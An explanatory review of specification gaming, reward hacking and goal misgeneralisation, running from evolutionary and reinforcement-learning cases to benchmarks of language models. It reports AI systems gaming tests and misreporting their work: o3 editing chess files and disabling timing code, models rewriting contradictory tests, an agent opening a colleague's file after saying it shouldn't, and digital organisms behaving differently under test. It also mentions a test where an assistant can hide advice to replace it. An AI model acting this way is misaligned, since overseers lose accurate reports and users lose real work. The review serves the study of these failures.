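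*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When the researchers rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack bricks. They therefore added smaller shaping rewards for reaching the brick and for grasping it. In one version, they calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm collected it by flipping the brick over. In another, the arm did not stack the brick, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

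The final version of the reward counts a brick as grasped only if it is at least 3 cm above the table, which it cannot be unless the arm is holding it. It also increases as the held brick approaches its place on the other one. With this reward, the arm learned the whole task. Popov and colleagues also found that they could avoid the problem altogether by starting some attempts partway through a successful one, which let the arm learn from the reward for the finished stack alone.

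Krakovna and colleagues use the flipped brick to illustrate a different cause, an incomplete description of the final outcome, because a brick can have its underside in the air without being on top of anything. In the original report, the fault was in an intermediate reward, so the case could go under either heading.

### Missing constraints

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures from connected blocks and scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their height into speed, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Nothing in the score required a creature to move under its own power. The fix was to let each body settle before scoring began, so that a fall earned nothing.

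Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, first scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some of the new creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times better. Krcah watched them and found that each was a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot up into the air. This was a second loophole, and Lehman and colleagues don't mention a third.

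Experts often leave out a constraint because they would never think of breaking it. An evolved lens system performed twice as well as two families of designs that another method had picked out as probably the best possible, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The system still met the formal specification, which evidently did not require the lenses to be usable.

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes early failures of GenProg, a system that evolves changes to a faulty program until the program passes a set of tests. One of the first programs it worked on was a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to the server. Five tests checked that the server still did its ordinary work, such as delivering a page, but apparently none covered legitimate POST requests. GenProg closed the hole by removing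 the POST function. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

In another trial, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked that the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Weimer notes that more tests helped here too.

### Flaws in the simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the brakes on the two drums that hold the cable. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. This was suspicious, and since the evolutionary program seemed to have no bugs, Feldt checked the simulator. The evolved software would have subjected a real pilot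 to an enormous force, but the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no force.

Feldt's objective accounted for human welfare by including the pilot's safety, but the simulator measured that safety wrongly in exactly the cases that the search favoured. Feldt later proposed using evolution deliberately to find bugs in software.

Fixing one flaw in a simulator does not always stop a search from exploiting another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find hollow cages like buckyballs. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke a different law of physics. The physicists then gave up on the collaboration.

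Krakovna and colleagues argue that such bugs also matter outside simulators, because they result from designers' false assumptions about the world, and designers can make many of those about the physical world too. They give the hypothetical example of a traffic-directing system whose designers never considered that the road network's own software might have security holes. The example shows why replacing the simulator with reality would remove only some of these failures.

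### Misled evaluators

If a rule is hard to write, people can judge the behaviour instead. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one. The agent then trains on the scores of a reward model fitted to these choices. One simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

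The evaluators preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, and training reinforced whatever movements produced such clips, so the behaviour required no intent to deceive.

Later accounts usually trace this case to the accompanying research paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), but the paper's main text reports a different case. The researchers trained a reward model for the table-tennis game Pong using only judgements gathered at the start. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people must keep giving feedback during training, because the agent's behaviour soon stops resembling anything in the early clips.

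Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. When Ofria varied the inputs to match the normal environment, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

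In one GenProg experiment, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in a file. A candidate program deleted the file and printed nothing, and the comparison counted this as a match. With the file gone, all the other candidates also received perfect scores. The researchers noticed the sudden increase in perfect scores, inspected the programs by hand and found that they were still broken. This is reward tampering, because the program deleted a file used to evaluate it.

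### Doing nothing and deleting the problem

Several cases look like a preference for simplicity. The game-playing program PlayFun paused Tetris indefinitely and so never lost. A reimplementation of AlphaGo learned to pass forever when its programmer allowed passing as a move. GenProg stayed within a limit on processor time by producing programs that slept forever.

Another case is closer to Node 1211, the machine in *Starfish*. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn from experience which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers had strictly alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every other item. As in 1211's first job, the feedback was correct, but a much simpler rule fitted it equally well. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling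 the order.

The evidence of specification gaming in program repair is systematic as well as anecdotal. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches that GenProg had produced for 105 defects. Of the 110 patches that gave correct output on the test inputs, 104 were equivalent to deleting a single piece of the program's functionality. The researchers then built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It correctly repaired three of the defects, while GenProg had correctly repaired two.

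GenProg's score counted passed tests and ignored length, so the deletions do not show a preference for short programs. GenProg produced deletions because many were easy to find, while a correct repair was often not among the changes it could make. Qi and colleagues report that another system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg's contained them for only three of those 20. The deletions therefore partly reflect GenProg's limited ability to find repairs.

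Evolution can also favour needless complexity. In early experiments, evolved programs accumulated junk code that had no effect on what they did. The junk protected them because it made a random change less likely to hit a part that mattered. The same kind of search can therefore produce an empty program or a bloated one, depending on which survives. Unlike such a search, 1211 prefers the simpler system for its own sake.

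### What a collection can and cannot show

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a sensible-looking score can go wrong. The collections add variety, with cases from evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning in games, robots, circuits and software. The oldest entries on the master list date from the early 1980s. Krakovna has found that people who hear one example tend to reply that the designer should just close the loophole. That reply is less convincing after fifty examples, because each loophole is obvious only in hindsight.

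The collections give only impressions of how often specification gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. They have long experience, but nobody had counted such cases, so they suggest a survey. They also say that many failures go unpublished because researchers tend to see them as a distraction from their original question, and journals expect a report of the final, successful experiment. The collections are probably missing dull failures too. For example, a reward that makes a robot slightly clumsier than it should be is not very interesting, and the master list's rule would exclude it.

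The collected stories about GenProg understate the problem, although a selection of striking stories might be expected to exaggerate it. They describe a few comic mishaps, while GenProg's creators had reported that it fixed 55 of the 105 defects. Qi and colleagues found that for 37 of those 55, none of the patches gave correct output even on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error.

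The stories may also make repair look too easy. Lehman and colleagues write that in all their GenProg cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to improved programs. But when Qi and colleagues corrected the tests, added new ones that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches at all. Better tests stopped the gaming without supplying the missing skill. (GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, now value it mainly as an existence proof that a computer can generate useful patches, a claim that a couple of correct ones can support.)

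The master list would be a very misleading guide to trends. Going by the dates of the sources it cites, 16 of its cases are from 2018, ten from 2019, none from 2020 and one from 2021. METR's reports on language models show that gaming continued after 2019, so the peak more likely reflects when people were sending in examples. The dates are also unreliable, since a noughts-and-crosses program that won by crashing its opponents in a 1997 class tournament is listed under 2018.

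The collections provide the least evidence about severity. Nearly all the cases took place in games, simulators or laboratories, where researchers could safely let a system fail. One of the few effects outside these settings came from programs that GenProg had altered. They emailed GenProg's developers so often that Amazon, whose computers the developers were renting, warned them that they looked like spammers. Qi and colleagues found a more serious danger in patches that introduced new security holes, which could have done damage if somebody had trusted the tests and installed the patches.

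## Experiments with learning agents in simulated worlds

In a simulator, researchers can rerun a case with a different score or a more capable agent, which someone collecting cases usually can't do. They write down both the proxy that the agent trains on and the true objective they judge it by, and they can make disasters happen as often as they like.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how the effects of a flawed reward change as the agent trained on it becomes more capable. They used four environments: road traffic with a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, a COVID-19 epidemic, a diabetic patient who needs insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments and paired each with a true reward.

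The proxies have three kinds of fault. Some give the right factors the wrong weights, for instance by penalising hard acceleration too little. Others measure a different concept from the intended one, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One covers too little of the road, measuring traffic speed only near a junction.

Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the number of adjustable parameters in the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases the true reward fell. In four of those five, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition.

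One of these cases involves cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. A self-driving car with a small neural network merges and slows the others a little, while one with a larger network stops on the slip road and never merges. Suppose ten cars would all drive at 80 km/h after a merge, but nine could drive at 100 km/h if the tenth stayed put. Staying put would raise the average speed from 80 to 90 km/h, so the proxy favours it, even though the tenth car would never complete its commute.

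Tests on small networks alone would have given little warning of this sudden change. It was sudden partly because a car either merges or does not, but emergency planners also face many all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to evacuate a town.

Other ways of making an agent more capable gave mixed results, so capability is evidently not a single quantity. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly unchanged. In Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, but Pan and colleagues list no such harm from larger networks.

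A flawed proxy can also turn out well. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and penalised it for shooting, although the game awards points for destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the true score did not suffer. (Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which also earned a high proxy reward.)

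Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, often strongly. The correlation was weaker in fully trained agents than in barely trained ones. Checking the correlation still has some value for catching a bad proxy, because the most closely correlated pairs showed no hacking.

The results show that the same kind of mistake can be harmless in one task and serious in another. The researchers wrote all nine proxies to be flawed, so the failure rate of five in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

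### The pandemic simulator

The epidemic experiment is the closest of these to an AI managing a disaster. Its simulator comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020). The standard simulated town has 1,000 people and hospital room for ten critically ill patients. Each simulated hour, people are at home, work, school, a shop or elsewhere, and may infect those they meet. The agent acts as the government and can move between five stages of restrictions, from none to a strict lockdown. It receives test results and hospital numbers but not the true number of infections.

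The reward that Kompella and colleagues used has no term for deaths. Each day, the agent loses 0.4 times the fraction by which critical patients exceed the hospital's capacity. It also loses 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5 for restrictions, where the stage runs from 0 to 4, plus a small amount for changing the stage. The hospital's capacity is ten, so ten critical patients bring no penalty and fifteen bring a penalty of 0.2. The penalty for the strictest lockdown is 0.1, the same as for exceeding capacity by a quarter.

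The learned policy nevertheless beat the best hand-written policy on every measure the researchers compared. Keeping the hospital below capacity also protects lives, because people are more likely to die when it is full. But the reward gives the agent no reason to prevent deaths while there are free beds.

Pan and colleagues based their version of the town on data from Austin, Texas, and tested two proxies. The first gave health too little weight. The second counted health and the economy but omitted the political cost of restrictions, which the true reward included.

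With the second proxy, the larger network tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, before intensive care filled up. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the true reward fell sharply, because strict rules lose political support when the public sees few signs of illness. More random testing in the population gave the agent better information, but the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

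This failure is almost the reverse of Node 1211's. The agent protected people's health and livelihoods well but neglected their consent, and an epidemiologist might call its policy a success. The proxy that gave health too little weight is closer to an objective that leaves out human welfare, yet Pan and colleagues report no fall in true reward from it. That is only mildly reassuring, because that proxy still gave health some weight.

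Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could spot the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. For the pandemic policies, one detector scored 88% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, and another scored 45%. No detector worked well on every task.

### Later trials with the same tasks

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained new agents on several of these tasks. They compared each agent with a baseline that imitated a reasonable existing approach: a standard model of human driving, a mix of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, or an established insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; values closer to zero are better.

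| Task | Baseline | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

In all three tasks, training on the proxy gave much worse results than imitation. In the pandemic task, the proxy again omitted political cost. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which uses the same task, reports that the resulting policy keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. Pan and colleagues gave a more favourable account, in which early action kept average restrictions low. Different training settings may explain the difference.

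In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues trained their agent to reduce the patient's health risk but took expected cost as the true objective, reasoning that a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest treatment. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger network reduced the risk but used so much insulin that its treatment cost more overall.

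Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, using a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin when the true objective was the patient's health. The agent did about eight times worse than the baseline. This is the clearest example here of an agent harming someone because its objective gave too little weight to their welfare. They also show a policy that left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. It tended to give only slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step, so someone checking the doses one at a time might have seen little wrong.

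The reversal also shows that researchers choose the "true" objective in a simulator. For the pandemic, Pan and colleagues' true reward balances health, the economy and political cost, while *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists infection severity, political disruption and the smoothness of policy. Such experiments can show that pursuing one quantity damages another, but not which quantity a government ought to pursue.

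These experiments are also only as informative as their simulator. Kompella and colleagues calibrated it lightly, mainly by matching the roughly 30 days that deaths took to peak in Sweden, and they warn that anyone using it for real decisions would have to recalibrate it with local experts. Each simulated person has a set probability of ignoring the rules in any hour, and political damage is represented by a number in the reward, so the experiments can't show how a real public would react to an early lockdown.

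The later trials also do not measure how often reward hacking happens. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings partly to make sure it would occur, which makes sense for testing remedies. Their results confirm that these proxies can fail badly, but the results come from tasks already known to produce failures.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The agents in all of these experiments had flawed rewards, but the game CoinRun shows that an agent can also go wrong with a correct one. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

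Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and added a control in which the coin was invisible. The agent's average reward was nearly the same whether or not it could see the coin, which suggests that it collected coins only when it happened to run into them. Langosco and colleagues' agent did slightly better than a policy that ignored the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) also reports the failure and suggests that its own standard agent's small gain may have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

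The agent's two connected parts learned different things, so "run to the end" does not quite describe what it learned either. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels. Its estimates were highest near the wall at the end, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. The critic's estimates implied that the agent should stop there, but it kept moving right in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to give high estimates near the wall, although only the coin was ever rewarded.

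Langosco and colleagues found related failures in mazes. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that choice was a failure depends on what the designers wanted, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

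In a third maze, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

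Shah and colleagues describe two failures in which the agent's own success changed its situation. In the first, an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around. In a 200-step test, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake.

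In the second, the agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and new trees grew faster when more were standing. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 22% with five trees left and one in a million with none. The agent learned continuously and could not restart. As it became better at cutting, it usually felled every tree, earned almost nothing for a long time, and only later learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees died out for good and further learning was useless. This is a serious problem for any plan to let an AI learn disaster management on the job.

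The language model Gopher made a milder mistake of the same kind. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values, in which the computer asked the user for each value before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?"

Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether such agents can be said to have a goal. It compares two explanations of an agent's path through a grid: the agent is heading for a particular square, or it is following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is directly ahead. The researchers tried the test on paths built to imitate each kind of failure. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the old goal location was goal-directed, but only 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. The test works in a small grid, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

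Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, and they say these examples give little information about how likely it is in practice. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also reports the failure in computer-generated grid worlds, where agents were trained with a standard method that varies the levels at random. It finds that training methods based on how far an agent falls short of the best possible result are more robust.

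### Why correct feedback was not enough

In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for touching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that sought the coin and an agent that simply moved right would both reach it and earn 10 points. As with 1211's files, the feedback was the same for both goals. The 100,000 levels had different layouts, but the coin was in the same relative position in all of them, so the agent learned to handle obstacles without being taught that the coin was the goal. The agent was no longer learning during the test, so missing a coin did not change its behaviour.

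Shah and colleagues give a worked example in which the learned goal is partly the reverse of the intended one. Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. She picks a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights score the three at −10, −12 and −13. An assistant with learned weights of 1, −5 and 2 scores them at 9, 1 and 3, so it predicts her choice correctly even though its weights favour high prices and night flights. If she must then choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight costing 4 and a night flight costing 9, her weights score them at −4 and −12, but the assistant scores them at 4 and 11 and books the night flight.

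The shield-collecting agent complicates this explanation, because its training did contain evidence of the right goal. It received points for the apples it ate and none for shields. But monsters were around so often in the first 25 steps that overvaluing shields lowered its score very little. Evidence that could distinguish two goals may be too rare, or affect the score too little, to change what the agent learns.

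The amount of evidence an agent needs varies by task. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the cheese maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

### Simplicity bias and shortcuts

Experiments on image and pattern recognition suggest that when two rules fit the training data equally well, a neural network often learns the simpler one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial datasets in which a simple feature and several more complex ones each predicted the right label. A single cut-off on the simplest kind of feature separated the two classes, while on a more complex feature the classes alternated in bands, so a classifier needed several cut-offs.

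The researchers then scrambled one kind of feature at a time. When they scrambled the simplest, the networks scored 0.5, which is no better than guessing. When they scrambled all the complex ones, the networks still scored a perfect 1. The networks had relied entirely on the simplest feature, and giving them more complex features to learn from did not change this. If the simple feature stopped predicting the label, such a network would have to guess, even if other features in its training data still worked.

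These datasets were artificial partly because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with a single hidden layer. These networks are far smaller than those in current AI systems, so the result supports the earlier experiments but does not show how strong the bias is in large models.

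The simplicity bias often helps, for the same reasons that Occam's razor helps in prediction. But *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that it can do harm even when the training data are balanced and contain no obvious misleading cue. If one group of examples is more complex for a model than another, the bias can widen the gap in its performance on the two.

Shortcut learning is relying on a cue that happens to predict the answer in training. Shah and colleagues cite, among other cases, a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, presumably because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Another classifier used snow to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers had deliberately chosen training photographs in which every wolf was in snow, so the ruler case is better evidence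 that shortcuts arise by accident.

The same explanation may apply to the CoinRun agent, since "move right" looks simpler than "find the coin", but Langosco and colleagues did not measure how simple either goal was. They offer another explanation for some cases. In the maze with chests, the agent could pick up keys more often than it could open chests, so keys gave it a more frequent sign of progress. The agent that followed a bad guide was also trained, as a separate task, to predict where the guide was, which further encouraged it to follow.

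### Simple rules and simple worlds

These experiments support the first half of Node 1211's story in *Starfish*, in which it learns the wrong goal from correct feedback. Watts wrote the novel about two decades before anyone demonstrated this in deep reinforcement learning.

The second half, in which the learned goal is a preference for simplicity, has much less support. Simplicity bias makes a network more likely to learn simple rules, whatever those rules are about, so it does not by itself make the network prefer simple worlds. "Move right" is a simple rule, but the right-hand end of a CoinRun level is no simpler than the left. "Keep the longer file" is as short a rule as "keep the shorter file", and a machine that followed it would favour complexity.

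A simplicity bias could still have contributed to 1211's mistake. If a file's complexity was easier to detect than its harmfulness, a network with that bias would probably learn to judge files by their complexity. The experiments make this plausible, although none of them trained an agent on a task like 1211's.

The step from files to living things is harder to support. The reinforcement-learning agents learned goals tied to what was on the screen, such as a direction, a corner, a colour or a kind of object, and pursued them in worlds that looked much like their training worlds. To apply a preference learned from computer files to two forms of life, 1211 would need a concept of simplicity abstract enough to cover both files and living things, and none of these agents showed anything comparable.

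## Tests of language models

A language model can read what a user wants, unlike the CoinRun agent, which could not be told in words that the coin was the goal. When a language model games a task, a tester can therefore check whether the instructions ruled out the trick and ask the model whether the user would approve of it.

### Chess and programming

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers at Palisade Research had language models play Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them, with access to the files that held the game. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, edited those files in a substantial fraction of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answer more directly, tried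 such tricks only after a hint that normal play would fail. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a small follow-up with an adapted version of the chess task and three other scenarios, found that o3 gamed the most, often after being told not to.

Chess results depend heavily on the wording of the request. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reused a chess task that told models to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Cheating fell sharply when the prompt instead asked models to show their chess ability against other players. A model might reasonably interpret an instruction to beat the best algorithms as permission to use one.

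METR's 0.7% rate for an early o3 came from a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the rate was 30.4%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites this second figure. METR suggests that o3 gamed RE-Bench more because it could read the whole scoring program there, though the tasks were also harder. In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to write very fast code. Instead, it wrote code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out. It also disabled part of the timing, so that the code seemed to take almost no time.

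METR had people do the same tasks, with more pay for higher scores, and knows of only one who gamed a task in this way. (People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions used them.) The counts for models are probably too low, because each of the two detection methods METR compared on the runs of an older Claude model missed some cases. Of the five cases found in total, a check of unusually high scores found three and an AI monitor found four.

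Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided most of this investigation in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description of what the code should do. They told the models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A solution that follows the description can't pass, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong result, it passed only 2.9%.

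Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others instead wrote code that detected the faulty test, counted how often the test had called it, or made every comparison come out equal.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected cheating here too. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told models both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. These instructions conflicted, so a model that passed the tests was still following one of them. Cheating also fell when models could flag a task for human attention and stop. On the larger tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less. A good part of the OpenAI models' gaming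 therefore came from having no accepted way to report that a task was impossible.

### Misunderstanding and disregard

A model can produce a forbidden solution because it misread the task. In one METR task, agents often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, wrongly assuming that somebody had supplied them. METR counted this as reward hacking but was unsure whether it was really cheating, since there were no answers to read. After some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its trick was what the user wanted.

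Confusion is a much weaker explanation for a model gaming a task when the prompt tells it not to. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and it still planned to game the task in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to game the task in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 could probably detect this.

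METR also relied on o3's ability to say, when asked later, that an exploit went against the user's intention. This shows that the model could classify the action correctly, but not that it did so while acting. What a model writes before it acts is better evidence of that. Phan and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's skill. After seven of its designs were rejected, it found the file containing a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file with its next command.

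Luo and colleagues try to distinguish the two kinds of failure when they audit test results. They call an undeserved pass a violation only if the record shows that the model used a specific trick, that it did so knowingly (unless the trick is deceptive in itself), and that the trick had a bearing on the grade. Other undeserved passes may be the fault of a weak test. Even with these rules, two of the researchers disagreed on 8 of the 39 runs that they both sorted into legitimate passes, violations and other undeserved passes. One was consistently harsher than the other.

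### Gaming outside programming

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings to test for specification gaming, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer-service agent has to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the test is whether it leaves the link out more often when the customer is angry. In another, an email assistant sees a message that recommends replacing it with a better assistant, and can tell the user to ignore the message. In a third, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by logging sales that don't count. All the leading models they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did worst, and two Claude models did best.

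They also compared four pairs of models, each before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of the earlier rate. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. The researchers could not tell whether the training had rewarded actual exploits or whether long reasoning makes any exploit easier to notice. Part of the rise came from greater competence, because some of the earlier models could not follow the harder settings well enough to game them.

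Phan and colleagues tested nine newer agents in ten kinds of work. In each task, the context makes clear that the agent should do the work itself, for instance because an interviewer is assessing it, but there is also a clue to somewhere it could find the answer. An agent counts as cheating only if it follows the clue. The table shows how often five of the agents cheated, as a percentage, in four kinds of work and on average across all ten.

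| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

The average is a rough summary because one of the ten categories measures how far a model bends its forecasts towards the user's views, not how often it cheats. The differences within each row are more informative, as they show that an agent's record in one kind of work is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Fable 5.1, for example, almost never called up a chess engine but always looked at a competitor's work when preparing documents for a client.

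Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after being told to submit its own work. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a similar pattern. The seven agents tested took illegitimate shortcuts in 57% of runs overall. Adding a rule to the prompt lowered the rate from 60% to 54%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%.

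### Whether newer models game less

Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs on five existing benchmarks, none of them designed to tempt models into violations. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, many agents found the official solution in the project's version history. Among the tasks that the compared models passed, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

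A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the count. This explains little of the fall in violations, because on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four. The test conditions also differed between models, including their access to the version history and the internet, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

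Results on CheatBench suggest that this sharp drop does not reflect a general improvement. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate on that benchmark was also zero for software engineering, where a model can again cheat by looking up an existing fix, but it was 90% for mathematical research and 100% for tedious calculations. Its developers may have trained it not to use one well-known trick.

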